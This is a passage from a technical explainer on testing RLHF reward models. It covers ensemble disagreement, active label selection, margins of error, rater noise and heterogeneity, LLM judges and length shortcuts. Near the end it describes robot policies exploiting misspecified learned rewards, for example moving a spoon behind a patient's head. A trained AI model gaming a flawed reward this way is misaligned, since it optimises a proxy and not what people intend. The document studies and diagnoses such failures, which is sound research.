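The method used to estimate uncertainty also matters. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) found that active selection clearly beat random selection with an ensemble of separate networks but not with dropout, which imitates an ensemble by switching off random parts of one network. In *LEMUR* (2026), choosing the most uncertain pairs gave a modest gain over random selection, but this mattered less than how much behaviour each clip showed.

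### No gain over random selection for text

Gleave and Irving applied the idea to language models, using human comparisons of Reddit summaries and a pretrained model with 417 million parameters. Each ensemble member started from the same pretrained model with a new random final layer, and trained on its own random half of the data, using each comparison twice.

For each label, they drew 16 comparisons at random and picked the most promising one, up to a total of 4,096. They tried three ways of picking:

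- the pair with a predicted probability closest to 50%
- the pair on which the members' probabilities varied most
- the pair that a randomly chosen member scored highest

None did significantly better than random selection, whether the researchers tested the resulting models on Reddit summaries or on news summaries.

The ensemble's average predictions were nevertheless well calibrated. When it gave a probability of about 70%, human raters agreed with it about 70% of the time. Calibration describes groups of pairs, so it doesn't show that the model can pick out individual mistakes. For example, a model that is right on 65% of pairs and always reports 65% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence gives no reason to check one pair before another.

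Gleave and Irving needed to know the right probability for every pair to test the spread directly, so they trained one reward model on all the human data and treated its probabilities as the truth. They drew labels from these probabilities to train new ensembles, then compared each ensemble's prediction error with the spread between its members.

The rank correlation between spread and error was 0.25 for an ensemble of three. The highest was 0.36, for an ensemble of 42. Larger language models did slightly better. Training every member on the same data instead of random halves made no significant difference.

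With a correlation of 0.36 between spread and error, checking the pairs with the highest spread finds more of the worst errors than checking at random, but still misses most of them. If spread and error follow a joint normal distribution after rescaling, the top tenth of pairs by spread contains about 25% of the top tenth by error, whereas a random tenth would contain 10%.

The real figure may be lower, because the researchers measured error against another reward model, and any bias that model shared with the ensemble did not count as an error. On the other hand, they studied only summarisation, and Gleave and Irving point out that random selection may be unusually hard to beat on such a narrow task.

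Gleave and Irving suspect that the ensemble members were too similar because they all started from one pretrained model. Fine-tuning needs little data because it stays close to the pretrained model, which also limits how far the members can differ. They suggest pretraining several smaller models instead. Their explanation fits a later finding by Eisenstein and colleagues that reward models disagree more when their pretraining seeds differ, though this finding does not show that the extra disagreement falls on the pairs the models are likely to misjudge.

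### Adding variety to the selection

*Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (Melo, Tigas and colleagues, 2024) gives another reason for the poor results. Labelling usually happens in batches, because retraining the model after every label would be impractical. If the runs disagree about one kind of prompt, a selection rule based on disagreement fills the batch with near-identical prompts of that kind, and once people have labelled a few, labelling the rest adds little information.

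Melo and colleagues started with BALD, a standard disagreement measure equal to the entropy of the members' average prediction minus the average entropy of their individual predictions. BALD is 0.22 for the unfamiliar pair above and 0.0006 for the divisive one. When they selected batches of Reddit comparisons by BALD alone, only about 70% of the prompts in a batch were distinct.

They therefore added a second term:

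value of a pair = disagreement + β × variety of the prompts selected so far, including this one

The variety term is high for prompts whose internal representations in the language model differ from those of the prompts already chosen, and β sets how much this term counts. Disagreement came from an ensemble of small networks that shared one frozen language model with 7 billion parameters.

This method needed 33% fewer labels than random selection to predict human choices equally well on Reddit summaries, and 68% fewer on news summaries. BALD alone was no better than random selection on the Reddit data, even with language models of 70 and 140 billion parameters. It did help on the news summaries, which differed from the training data.

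Results got worse when Melo and colleagues removed either term, so disagreement did contribute. But much of the gain came from avoiding duplicates, which is unrelated to finding wrong scores. A developer therefore can't conclude from a 33% reduction in labels that disagreement identifies a third of the mistakes.

Newer studies still disagree about which pairs are worth labelling. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) recommends pairs whose answers have nearly equal rewards, because they are the most ambiguous. Gleave and Irving warn that human labels for ambiguous pairs can be so noisy that the model learns less from them.

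The Bradley–Terry formula helps reconcile the two views. One label provides p(1 − p) of information about the score difference, which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and 0.09 at p = 0.9. Labels on near-ties are therefore the most informative about the size of the difference. But if the runs already give similar differences close to zero, another label adds little.

Selecting which comparisons to label may also help less with modern language models. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) tested selection for direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The method picked prompts on which the language model was uncertain, then filtered the pairs of answers by their difference in reward. Random selection was hard to beat with the same number of labels, possibly because a strong model's own answers already provide a rich set of comparisons.

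*Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025) sends doubtful pairs to a stronger language model instead of to people, and uses its verdicts immediately in reinforcement learning. This saves human time, but it can correct a mistake only if the uncertainty score flags the pair and the stronger model doesn't make the same mistake.

### Comparing ways to estimate uncertainty

Most studies try a single method of estimating uncertainty, so their results are hard to compare. *RewardUQ* tested four methods under the same conditions:

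- 20 small networks on top of one frozen language model
- 8 sets of added weights, each adjusting all the layers of the language model
- one language model run 20 times with dropout, whose probabilities for an answer serve as its score
- a single linear output layer with a formula for the uncertainty of its weights

Each method gives an answer a score r and an uncertainty u, which define an interval from r − βu to r + βu. Suppose β is 2 and answer A has a score of 2.0 with an uncertainty of 0.3, so its interval runs from 1.4 to 2.6. If answer B has a score of 0.5 with the same uncertainty, its interval runs from −0.1 to 1.1. The intervals don't overlap, so *RewardUQ* counts the prediction that A is better as confident.

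The confident-true rate is the share of all pairs on which the model is confident and right, and the confident-false rate is the share on which it is confident and wrong. Suppose a model gets 700 of 1,000 pairs right. If it is confident on 400 of those 700 and on 60 of the 300 it gets wrong, its rates are 40% and 6%. The model is then confident on 46% of pairs and right on 87% of those.

To rank the methods, the researchers combined the two rates with the overall accuracy a:

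ranking score = confident-true rate / (a + 0.2(1 − a)) − confident-false rate / ((1 − a) + 0.2a)

The model in the example scores 0.39. If it were equally accurate but confident about every pair, its rates would be 70% and 30% and its score would fall to 0.24.

The researchers trained models on three preference datasets and tested them on RewardBench. The linear layer performed best in most settings but did worse than the 20 small networks when both were trained on UltraFeedback.

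The starting model and its size mattered more than the method. The researchers compared ordinary Qwen 3 models with versions that another team had trained as reward models on about 26 million comparisons. Starting from the reward models raised both accuracy and the confident-true rate. The benefit was greatest for the methods that keep the language model frozen, because they depend entirely on its existing representation of the answers. Gains shrank as the models got larger, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence.

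These results all come from fixed test pairs. *RewardUQ* did not test the methods during reinforcement learning, because the researchers wanted to separate the quality of the uncertainty estimates from the effects of policy training. We therefore can't tell from its rankings which method would best detect errors in an optimised policy's answers.

### How much of the spread is the free constant?

If the constant C(x) differs between runs, it widens the intervals of both answers, so a choice can look doubtful even when every run agrees on it. *RewardUQ* therefore trains ensembles with the term that keeps scores centred near zero, and warns that developers often overlook this step.

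The same question arises in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, where ten identically configured reward models gave widely different scores to a correct answer about who created Superman. On each of four parts of RewardBench, the median variance of the ten scores for a preferred answer was above 3, a standard deviation of more than 1.7. If all of this variation reflected real disagreement about quality, the disagreement would be large, since raising an answer's score by 1.7 can raise its predicted probability of being preferred from 50% to 85%.

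To see how much is real, a developer can compare the variance of the scores with the variance of the score differences. Suppose each answer's score has variance V across runs, and a share κ of that variance is common to both answers in a pair. Then

variance of the score difference = 2V(1 − κ)

For V = 4, a variance of 8 in the difference means the two scores have no variation in common. A variance of 2 means three quarters of the variance in each score is common to both answers and has no effect on the choice. A variance of 0 means the runs differ only by constants.

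The researchers examined score differences, which also varied substantially between the ten models. The constants therefore can't explain all of the original spread, but this result doesn't show how much of it they caused. Runs can also disagree about the size of a difference and still choose the same answer. If five runs put answer A ahead by 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 points, the variance is 2, but all five prefer A.

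### A penalty that follows the variance

*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* also proposes a way to use the spread during reinforcement learning. The new method multiplies the usual KL penalty by the variance of the answer's score:

average of [score − variance × log(new probability / starting probability)]

The policy can then move freely towards answers on which the models agree, while answers with disputed scores stay closer to their starting probability.

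Differing constants can distort this penalty, as they can any rule that penalises spread.

To test the variance penalty, the researchers trained 80 small GPT-2 policies with it and 80 with the ordinary method, then scored their answers with a larger reward model. The average score was 0.34 with the penalty and 0.31 without it, a difference that could easily be chance. But only 5% of the policies trained with the penalty did worse than the starting policy, compared with 29% of those trained without it.

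Part of this benefit may come from a stronger penalty overall. The ordinary method multiplied the penalty by 1, while the variances measured on RewardBench were typically above 3, so the new penalty was probably much stronger on most answers. A fair test of whether the spread identifies which answers need a stronger penalty would include a third group of policies, with a uniform penalty of the same average strength.

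The mathematical argument for the method assumes that each score equals the true reward plus random noise that averages to zero and is independent across answers. In a simulation that met these assumptions, with three possible answers, the chance of doing worse than the starting policy fell from 39% to 0.15%.

Reward models are unlikely to meet these assumptions. If all ten models overrate padded answers, their shared error does not average to zero. It also adds nothing to the variance, so the penalty does not discourage padding. The noise is not independent either, because the same bias raises the score of every padded answer.

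A developer can check the first assumption with human comparisons. Suppose, over 1,000 pairs, the ensemble gives the longer answer an average 62% chance of being preferred, but people choose it 54% of the time. The average error is 8 percentage points in favour of length, about five times its standard error of 1.6 points. A gap this large would be very unlikely if the errors averaged to zero. The same calculation works for any feature the developer can measure, such as lists or a confident tone.

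### Validating the signal

Before relying on disagreement, a developer should test it on human-labelled pairs that were not used in training. The test should use the same runs that will later produce the warnings, since the runs in a different ensemble may disagree to a different degree.

For each pair, the developer subtracts one answer's score from the other's in every run, which cancels the constants, and then takes the standard deviation of these differences across runs. If several people rated each pair, the error is the gap between the predicted probability and the share of raters who chose the first answer. With one rating per pair, the developer can only record whether the ensemble's choice matches the label.

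The next step is to correlate spread with error. With one label per pair, the correlation will look small even if the signal is useful, because a single right-or-wrong result is very noisy. A plot of accuracy is easier to interpret. To make one, the developer sorts the pairs by spread, sets aside those with the most spread, and measures accuracy on the rest.

Suppose the developer has 1,000 labelled pairs of ordinary answers and 1,000 pairs written by a policy trained against the ensemble. The table shows the results of setting aside 200 more pairs at a time.

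| Pairs kept, lowest spread first | Accuracy on ordinary answers | Accuracy on the optimised policy's answers |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 70% | 60% |
| 800 | 74% | 61% |
| 600 | 77% | 61% |
| 400 | 80% | 62% |
| 200 | 82% | 62% |

Disagreement is a useful signal on ordinary answers. The 200 most doubtful pairs contain 94 of the 300 errors, while 200 random pairs would contain about 60. But the correlation between errors and spread, with spread divided into five equal groups, is only 0.22. Even here, people who check only the 200 most doubtful pairs will miss 206 errors, including 36 among the 200 pairs with the smallest spread.

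On the optimised policy's answers, the 200 most doubtful pairs contain 87 of 400 errors, barely more than the 80 expected by chance. The correlation is 0.03, which is about its standard error. The warnings are almost useless during reinforcement learning, but a developer who had tested them only on ordinary answers would expect them to work there.

A similar collapse occurred in models that predict the results of a simulated robot's actions. Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, measured the rank correlation between the disagreement of five such models and their prediction error. It was 0.68 for actions like those in the robot's usual behaviour and 0.03 for random actions. In two other families of models, tested on a mix of familiar and unfamiliar situations, the correlations were 0.78 and 0.42, so disagreement can still indicate error outside the training data.

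The answers for the last test should come from a policy trained with the method the developer plans to use. A policy trained with a penalty on spread tends to avoid answers on which the runs disagree, so the runs are more likely to share the errors that remain. The developer also has to repeat the test as training continues, because the policy's answers keep changing.

Finally, the developer should compare the spread with a simpler signal, the size of the average score difference. Reward models make more mistakes when they rate two answers almost equally, and a single run can identify those pairs. If setting aside the 200 pairs with the smallest difference also raises accuracy from 70% to 74%, the extra runs have not flagged errors any better than the score difference does. To test whether the spread adds information, the developer can group pairs with similar score differences and check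 whether the model is wrong more often on those with more spread.

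## Testing against held-out human judgement

The most direct test of a reward model is its accuracy on held-out human comparisons. This accuracy is easy to calculate, but it is harder to decide which comparisons to hold out and how much to trust the people who made them.

### Choosing what to hold out

Holding out random pairs is the easiest way to make a test set, but it inflates measured accuracy the most. InstructGPT's raters ranked up to nine answers to a prompt, which yields up to 36 pairs. If 30 of those 36 pairs go into the training set and six into the test set, the model has almost certainly trained on every answer in the test set. It may also have learned that A beat B and B beat C, which lets it predict that A beats C without having learned anything general about quality. Holding out every pair from a given prompt prevents this.

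| What the developer holds out | What a good result supports |
|---|---|
| Random pairs | The model fits these raters' choices among answers it has mostly seen |
| Whole prompts | It predicts the same raters on new prompts of the same kind |
| Raters | It predicts other people from the same pool |
| A later period | It still works after prompts, answers and tastes have changed |
| Answers from a new policy | It can rank the answers that this policy writes |

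A developer only needs to hold out prompts to test whether a preference model predicts the judgements of its own raters. Testing whether the model represents the people it will serve requires raters recruited from among those people. Testing whether it stays accurate under optimisation requires answers from a policy trained to maximise its score.

The age of held-out judgements matters because language models change quickly. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses 16,038 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between the answers of two anonymous models. The votes came from 6,120 people and covered 20 models. Because the site keeps collecting votes, researchers can draw a fresh set when new models appear, which also reduces the risk that test pairs have leaked into training data. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh,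 Xu and colleagues, 2026) treats newer models' answers, older models' answers and unseen questions as three separate tests for a judge, and a split by prompt covers only the last.

### How many pairs a test needs

If a model gets a share p of n independent pairs right, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

If a preference model agrees with human judgement on 70% of 1,000 held-out pairs, the 95% margin of error is 2.8 percentage points, so its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 67% to 73%. Halving the margin takes four times as many pairs, and a margin of one point takes about 8,100.

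Testing more seeds on the same 1,000 pairs does not remove the error from sampling those pairs. If the pairs happen to be easy, every run's accuracy will look too high. For one finished model, the other runs don't change the margin of error. They reduce it slightly if the developer wants to estimate the average accuracy of the training recipe. In the earlier example of runs with 70% accuracy and 94% agreement, two runs were both right on 67% of pairs. The covariance between runs is therefore 0.67 − 0.70² = 0.18, compared with a variance of 0.21 for each run, so even an unlimited number of seeds would only reduce the margin from 2.8 points to 2.6.

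Extra seeds can even make a model look more accurate than it is. If a developer trains 20 such runs, all equally good, and keeps the one with the best test result, that result will be about one point above the average by luck alone. The developer therefore needs one set of pairs for choosing a model and another for reporting its accuracy.

The formula also assumes that the pairs are independent. Suppose the 1,000 pairs consist of ten for each of 100 prompts, and the model's results on two pairs from the same prompt have a correlation of 0.2. The variance is then 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8 times as large, and the margin grows from 2.8 points to 4.8. A developer can allow for this by resampling whole prompts with replacement, recalculating the accuracy each time, and using the spread of the results to estimate the margin. The same applies to raters if a few people supplied most of the labels.

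### The ceiling set by noisy labels

An accuracy of 70% can be better than it looks, because raters disagree. Even a model that always chooses the answer most raters would choose will miss the labels of raters in the minority.

To find the ceiling, suppose that on every pair each rater independently chooses the majority's answer with probability s. Two raters agree if both choose that answer or both choose the other one:

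agreement = s² + (1 − s)²

If two raters agree on 73% of pairs, solving for s gives

s = (1 + √(2 × 0.73 − 1)) / 2 ≈ 0.84

The perfect model would therefore match a single label 84% of the time. This is higher than the agreement between two raters because the noise comes from one rater instead of two.

The calculation fails if some pairs are noisier than others. Suppose everyone agrees on 46% of pairs and the other 54% are coin tosses. Two raters still agree on 73% of pairs (0.46 + 0.27), but now even a perfect model matches only 73% of labels. In general, if raters agree at rate A, the ceiling on a model's accuracy is between A and (1 + √(2A − 1))/2. InstructGPT's raters agreed 72.6% of the time, so the ceiling was between 72.6% and 83.6%. Its reward model had an accuracy of 72.4%, which is between 0.2 and 11.2 points below the ceiling.

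More ratings per pair can narrow the range, but three are not enough, because all three raters would agree on 59.5% of pairs in both of the cases above. Ten raters would be enough to tell the cases apart. They would all agree on about 17% of pairs if all pairs were equally noisy, and on 46% if some were clear and the others were coin tosses.

Raters' choices may also not be independent. If the rating page always shows the same answer on the left, and people tend to pick the left one, they will agree more often without judging any better. Randomising the positions for each rater removes this problem.

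For real datasets, Halpern and colleagues reported majority shares of 63% for MultiPref, 74% for HelpSteer2 and 84% for Reddit summaries, which are direct estimates of the ceiling. If all pairs were equally noisy, two raters would agree on about 53%, 62% and 73% of pairs respectively. These shares are only a rough guide, because they depend on how researchers count ties and how many people rated each pair. Even three people choosing at random will produce an average majority share of 75%. A developer can avoid this inflation by comparing each rater with the majority of the others.

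Given s, the developer can also estimate how often the model sides with the majority. If that share is a, and the model does equally well on close and clear pairs, then

measured accuracy = a × s + (1 − a) × (1 − s)

With s = 0.84, a measured accuracy of 70% corresponds to a = 79%.

Taking the majority of five labels for each test pair would raise the ceiling from 84% to 97%. However, 5,000 labels give a more precise estimate of *a* when spread over 5,000 pairs (a margin of 1.9 points) than when concentrated on 1,000 (2.8 points). A sensible plan is to buy single labels for most pairs and repeated labels for a few hundred, to learn how noisy the labels are. Repeated labels from independent raters could also serve as the two anchors in Afrin and Shihab's correction.

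### Comparing probabilities with vote shares

When several people label the same comparison, the developer can run a stricter test by comparing the model's predicted probability for each answer with the share of raters who chose it. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) describes one way to collect these shares. For each scenario, ten people from a pool of 550 chose the better of two actions or marked the choice as neutral. About 7% of the replies were neutral, and the researchers counted each of these as half a vote for each action.

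Ten votes still give only a rough share. If 70% of all raters prefer answer A, the share among ten of them has a standard error of 14 points, so a model that predicts 70% has not clearly failed if six out of ten chose A. Over many pairs, the developer can estimate this noise and subtract it. With k raters per pair,

model's squared error ≈ average of (prediction − share)² − average of share × (1 − share)/(k − 1)

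If the first average is 0.040 and the second is 0.018, the model's own squared error is about 0.022, so its probabilities are typically off by about 15 percentage points.

With one label per pair, the developer can only check calibration over groups of pairs, which can hide large errors. Suppose the model predicts that 70% of raters will prefer the first response in each pair of a group, but 90% prefer it in half the pairs and 50% in the rest. The average is still 70%, so the model passes the check, although it is wrong by 20 percentage points on every pair.

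### Raters who want different things

A reward model can match every vote share and still be a poor guide to what helps people. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, examined the effects of what they call hidden context, which is anything that affects the raters' choices but is missing from the reward model's input. Examples include the rater's income, the day of the week, and the criterion the rater was applying.

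Their example is a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Some of its answers mention the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, but most users have high incomes and would rather read about something else. Suppose 80% of users have high incomes and lose 1 unit of benefit from seeing this information, while the other 20% gain 10. The average benefit is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2, so including it does more good than harm. But 80% of the labels favour answers without it, so the reward model learns to score answers that include it lower. That model matches 80% of held-out labels from the same users, which is the highest accuracy possible.

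Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Bradley–Terry training combines such raters' judgements by Borda count, a voting rule that ranks answers by their average chance of beating another answer. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs and a model flexible enough to fit them.

Borda count can disagree with majority rule. Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, and 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the others 60% of the time. B beats A 40% of the time and C every time, for an average of 70%, so the reward model scores B highest even though most raters prefer A to B. If the developer leaves C out of the data, A comes first. The order of two answers can depend on which other answers the developer collected, and retraining with a new seed would give the same order each time.

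Even when raters are merged, the learned order matches the order of average benefit if the variation between raters is independent from answer to answer and has the same distribution for every answer, as with ordinary random noise. The Pell Grant answer breaks this condition because opinions about it vary far more than opinions about most answers. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover average benefit from anonymous comparisons, however many there are.

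Researchers tested the effect on a public dataset in which some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. They trained three reward models on different parts of the data, then used the models to compare safe answers with harmful ones that chatbots had been tricked into giving.

| Training labels | Preferred the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
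| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, merged | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The merged model's 68.2% accuracy looks respectable, but a developer who saw only that figure would not know that the model preferred a harmful answer a quarter of the time. Reporting accuracy separately for each criterion or group of raters exposes the problem, provided someone recorded which criterion or group each label came from.

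When nobody recorded which criterion each label followed, a change to the model can help. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained models that give each answer a range of possible scores instead of one. The range widened where labels conflicted. Differences between answers explained at least 0.77 of the variation in scores when the labels covered only helpfulness or only harmlessness, but 0.53 when they covered both. One of the models preferred the harmful answer in 32.1% of cases when judged by its average score, but in 13.4% when judged by the low end of its range, with no loss of accuracy on helpfulness.

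Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, model a different kind of variation, in how closely raters' choices follow the reward. They estimate this "rationality" parameter together with the reward. If one rater's choices follow the reward four times as strongly as another's, the same difference in score might lead the first to pick the better answer 88% of the time and the second 62%. The method also gives confidence intervals for rewards, which a developer can use to check whether the difference between two answers is larger than the noise. Because it assumes one underlying reward, it suits careless raters better than the Pell Grant case, where students with different incomes want opposite things.

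Asking raters to rank three or more answers may help more than adding raters. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, show that when each person provides only limited data, such rankings can identify the different preferences in a population, but choices between two answers cannot, even with an unlimited number of people.

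### Raters without settled opinions

Explanations based on hidden context assume that each rater has a preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that raters often have no settled opinion and answer only because the task requires it. Political scientists have known about this problem since 1964, when Philip Converse reported that many people's answers to the same survey question were almost unrelated from one interview to the next.

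In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) built a dataset by having 100 people rate the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues divided the raters into a more consistent and a less consistent half, repeatedly drew five at a time, and called a prompt harmful if most of the five rated it above 50. Removing the less consistent raters flipped the majority's verdict for 18.6% of prompts.

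The headline figure is weaker than it sounds. In an appendix, the researchers report that 17 of the 150 prompts (11%) flipped when they used only the more consistent half, and another 11 flipped when they used only the less consistent half. Together, that is 28 prompts, or 18.7%, so the headline figure may combine the two.

"Inconsistent" also has an unusual meaning here. The researchers compared how much a person's ratings varied among prompts on one theme, such as privacy, with how much they varied in random sets of prompts rated by the same person. Someone who carefully separates mild privacy questions from serious ones could therefore count as inconsistent, even though the researchers never asked anyone the same question twice.

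PluriHarms is also far from typical because Li and colleagues deliberately chose borderline prompts, aiming to draw 64% of them from the three middle levels of an eleven-level scale. The more consistent half of raters gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average. A shift of that size changes many verdicts when ratings are near 50, but few when they are near 5 or 95. The data don't show which half was right, and Ghafouri and colleagues say it remains unknown whether filtering raters this way produces better reward models.

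The evidence from repeated ratings is more convincing. PRISM, a dataset of conversations that people rated out of 100, contains 683 cases in which one person rated nearly the same prompt and answer twice. In 136 of these cases (20%), the two ratings differed by at least 15 points. One person rated a chatbot's reply to "Hello" three times, at 10, 50 and 100. In PluriHarms, where three pairs of prompts made essentially the same request in different words, 17% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. However, three pairs are very few, and one researcher decided which wordings were equivalent.

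Developers can cheaply check how consistent their own raters are. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each person's items, with at least 20 other items between the original and the repeat. On a job of 10,000 ratings at $0.50 each, repeating 5% adds $250. Reversing the order of the two answers in some repeats would also show how much position affects the ratings.

Comparing how often raters repeat their own choices with how often they agree with one another helps separate noise from real disagreement. Suppose raters repeat their own choice on 85% of pairs but agree with one another on only 73%. If all their disagreements were momentary noise, the two rates would be equal, so the gap points to lasting differences between people. Li and colleagues found signs of such differences in PluriHarms. People with more experience of online abuse tended to rate prompts as more harmful, and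 people with more education tended to rate them as less harmful, although personal traits alone explained only about 2% of the variation in ratings.

Asking raters to judge the same items again won't reveal that one of them is consistently answering the wrong question. If one person takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, both may repeat their choices perfectly. Interviewing a few raters about how they read the instructions is a better check.

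### Can the majority be the right target?

One reply to these objections is that a reward model needs some target, and the considered judgement of most users is a reasonable one. That judgement is public and measurable, and it does not depend on the developer's opinion of what users should want. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a developer can defensibly train even on an unstable preference, since someone who chooses answer A in 75% of contexts still has a weak preference for it. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that the obvious alternative, giving more weight to people who feel more strongly, could be dangerous if it means catering to those with the most extreme views.

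This reply works well for matters of taste, such as how formal an answer should be, where the minority loses little by being outvoted. It works badly when a minority has much more at stake, as in the Pell Grant example, or when the question has a factual answer that most raters don't know. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, a study of how to train one policy for people who disagree, concludes that such a policy should optimize the average reward across user types, which requires some information about who the raters are.

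Ordinary training does not guarantee that the model will favour the majority's choice either, as the Borda example showed. A developer who wants to defend majority judgement as the target should therefore specify the population, give raters enough time and information to judge properly, and test the model against majority votes from that population.

### Language models in place of human raters

Human labels are expensive, and a strong language model can judge thousands of pairs in the time a person takes to judge a few. But a test that uses the language model's labels measures agreement with that model rather than with people. A language model labelled the pairs in UltraFeedback, for example, so a reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs only measures how well it imitates that language model.

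*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that an accurate judge can still give misleading results. Suppose a language model used as the judge matches human labels on 85% of pairs. A reward model that matches the human labels on 70% of pairs could score anywhere from 55% to 85% against this judge, and it scores highest if it shares the judge's mistakes. In the worst case for ranking, several reward models are right on every pair the judge gets right and also on some pairs the judge gets wrong. Each additional correct choice counts as an error, so the judge ranks the models in reverse order of accuracy.

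A small set of human labels can correct the bias:

corrected accuracy = accuracy against the judge on many pairs + (accuracy against people − accuracy against the judge) on the human-labelled pairs

Suppose a reward model agrees with the judge on 80% of 100,000 pairs. On 500 human-labelled pairs, it agrees with the judge 79% of the time and with people 71% of the time. The corrected estimate of its agreement with people on the larger set is then 80% + (71% − 79%) = 72%.

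Dorner and colleagues then ask how many human labels this saves. Let ρ be the correlation between being right according to people and being right according to the judge. They prove that no unbiased method can do better than multiplying the effective number of human labels by

1 / (1 − ρ²)

and that ρ² is at most 0.5 if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates. The factor is then at most 2. To match the precision of 1,000 human labels, a developer would need at least 500, even with a million free verdicts from the judge.

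A more accurate judge can save more human labels. If it makes a fraction ε of the evaluated model's errors, this type of correction can reduce the number of labels by a factor of up to 2/ε, so a judge with half as many errors could cut them to a quarter. But label noise limits the judge's measured accuracy. If the ceiling is 84%, even a perfect judge disagrees with 16% of single labels. If the reward model disagrees with 30%, ε is at least 0.53, and the developer would still need about 27% of the human labels.

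In experiments with models from 2023 and 2024, the savings were mostly below the theoretical limit. The factor stayed below 2 on a set of expert-judged chatbot answers. On a multiple-choice exam, it exceeded 2 only when leading models judged a much weaker one, though it rose slightly when the judge gave probabilities instead of verdicts. The proof assumes that the items to label are chosen at random, so a developer may do somewhat better by choosing them more cleverly.

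Newer judges are better but still biased. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) compared eight language models as judges and found that more accurate ones were less affected by the order of the answers. But MiniMax-M2.7, one of the stronger judges, still changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the researchers swapped the order. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) shows that comparisons alone can't separate an answer's quality from the judge's bias toward certain styles of presentation. It recommends testing any assumption about that bias with a few trusted labels for each judge and task.

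Developers also have to repeat the correction for each reward model. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that comparing two models is more fragile than measuring one, because a correction that suits the first may not suit the second. If a judge scores long answers higher than it should, it will overstate the accuracy of a reward model that rewards length and understate the accuracy of one that doesn't. A developer choosing between two reward models should have people label the pairs on which the models disagree, since only those pairs determine which model is more accurate.

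## Testing what the reward model responds to

Held-out accuracy doesn't show why a reward model picks one answer over another. If better answers also tend to be longer or more neatly formatted, a model can do well by responding to length or format. It will then overrate bad answers that are long and neat.

### How a word count can score 65%

Suppose the preferred answer is the longer one in 65% of a dataset's pairs. A rule that always picks the longer answer has an accuracy of 65% on the training pairs and on held-out pairs from the same source. Models trained with different seeds can all learn this rule, so a seed test would not expose it.

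A developer can look for this shortcut by splitting the held-out pairs according to whether people preferred the longer answer. The table shows the accuracy of three possible models.

| Model | Longer answer preferred (650 pairs) | Shorter answer preferred (350 pairs) | All 1,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts words only | 100% | 0% | 65% |
| Relies partly on length | 90% | 33% | 70% |
| Ignores length | 70% | 70% | 70% |

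The last two models have the same overall accuracy, but one is wrong on two thirds of the pairs where people preferred the shorter answer.

Such a gap doesn't prove that the model relies on length. Longer answers often contain more useful information, and a model that rewards useful information will also do better on pairs where the longer answer won. To tell whether the model rewards length or information, the developer has to change an answer's length without changing its content.

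### Accurate models that learned the wrong cause

It is hard to prove that a reward model has learned the wrong thing when nobody knows the true reward. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) avoids this problem by using simulated robot tasks with known reward formulas. The researchers used these formulas to label the 52,326 training comparisons for each task, so the labels contained no rater errors. They then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward.

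| Task | Reward model's test accuracy | Success rate, learned reward | Success rate, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feed a patient | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In the feeding task, the spoon should end up close to the patient's mouth, and in most training examples it approached from the front. If positions in front of the mouth are positive and positions behind it are negative, a spoon at 2 cm ranks above one at 10 cm whether the rule is "smallest distance" or "lowest number". The examples where the spoon approached from the front therefore fit both rules. The reward model learned something like the second rule, which ranks a spoon 10 cm behind the mouth above one at the mouth, so the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the patient's head.

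In the reaching task, the true reward depends only on the arm's distance from its target and the effort of its movements. The reward model also received the arm's joint angles and speeds, and in the training data high speed happened to correlate slightly with high reward. The policy trained on the learned reward made the arm fold up and spin. Under the learned reward, this policy scored 45.0 on average, while the policy trained on the true reward scored 3.4, so the fault was in the reward model, not the policy's training. Removing the irrelevant inputs greatly improved the result.

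When Tien and colleagues added noise to the labels, the reward models' test accuracy stayed high, but the resulting policies got much worse. Some reward models with 99.5% validation accuracy led to worse policies than others with 98.5%.

These reward models were small networks that took a list of measurements as input, so the researchers could delete the irrelevant ones. The developer of a reward model for language can't remove length from a text, and so has to test how much length affects the model's scores.

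### Changing one property at a time

To test what the reward model responds to, the developer needs a contrastive stress test, which changes one property of an answer. The developer should decide beforehand how the change should affect the human ranking, because it is easy to excuse a result afterwards.

In an invariance test, the developer makes a change that should not affect the reward model's ranking. In a directional test, the developer makes one that should raise or lower a score. For some changes, the developer can't know what the effect should be without asking people.

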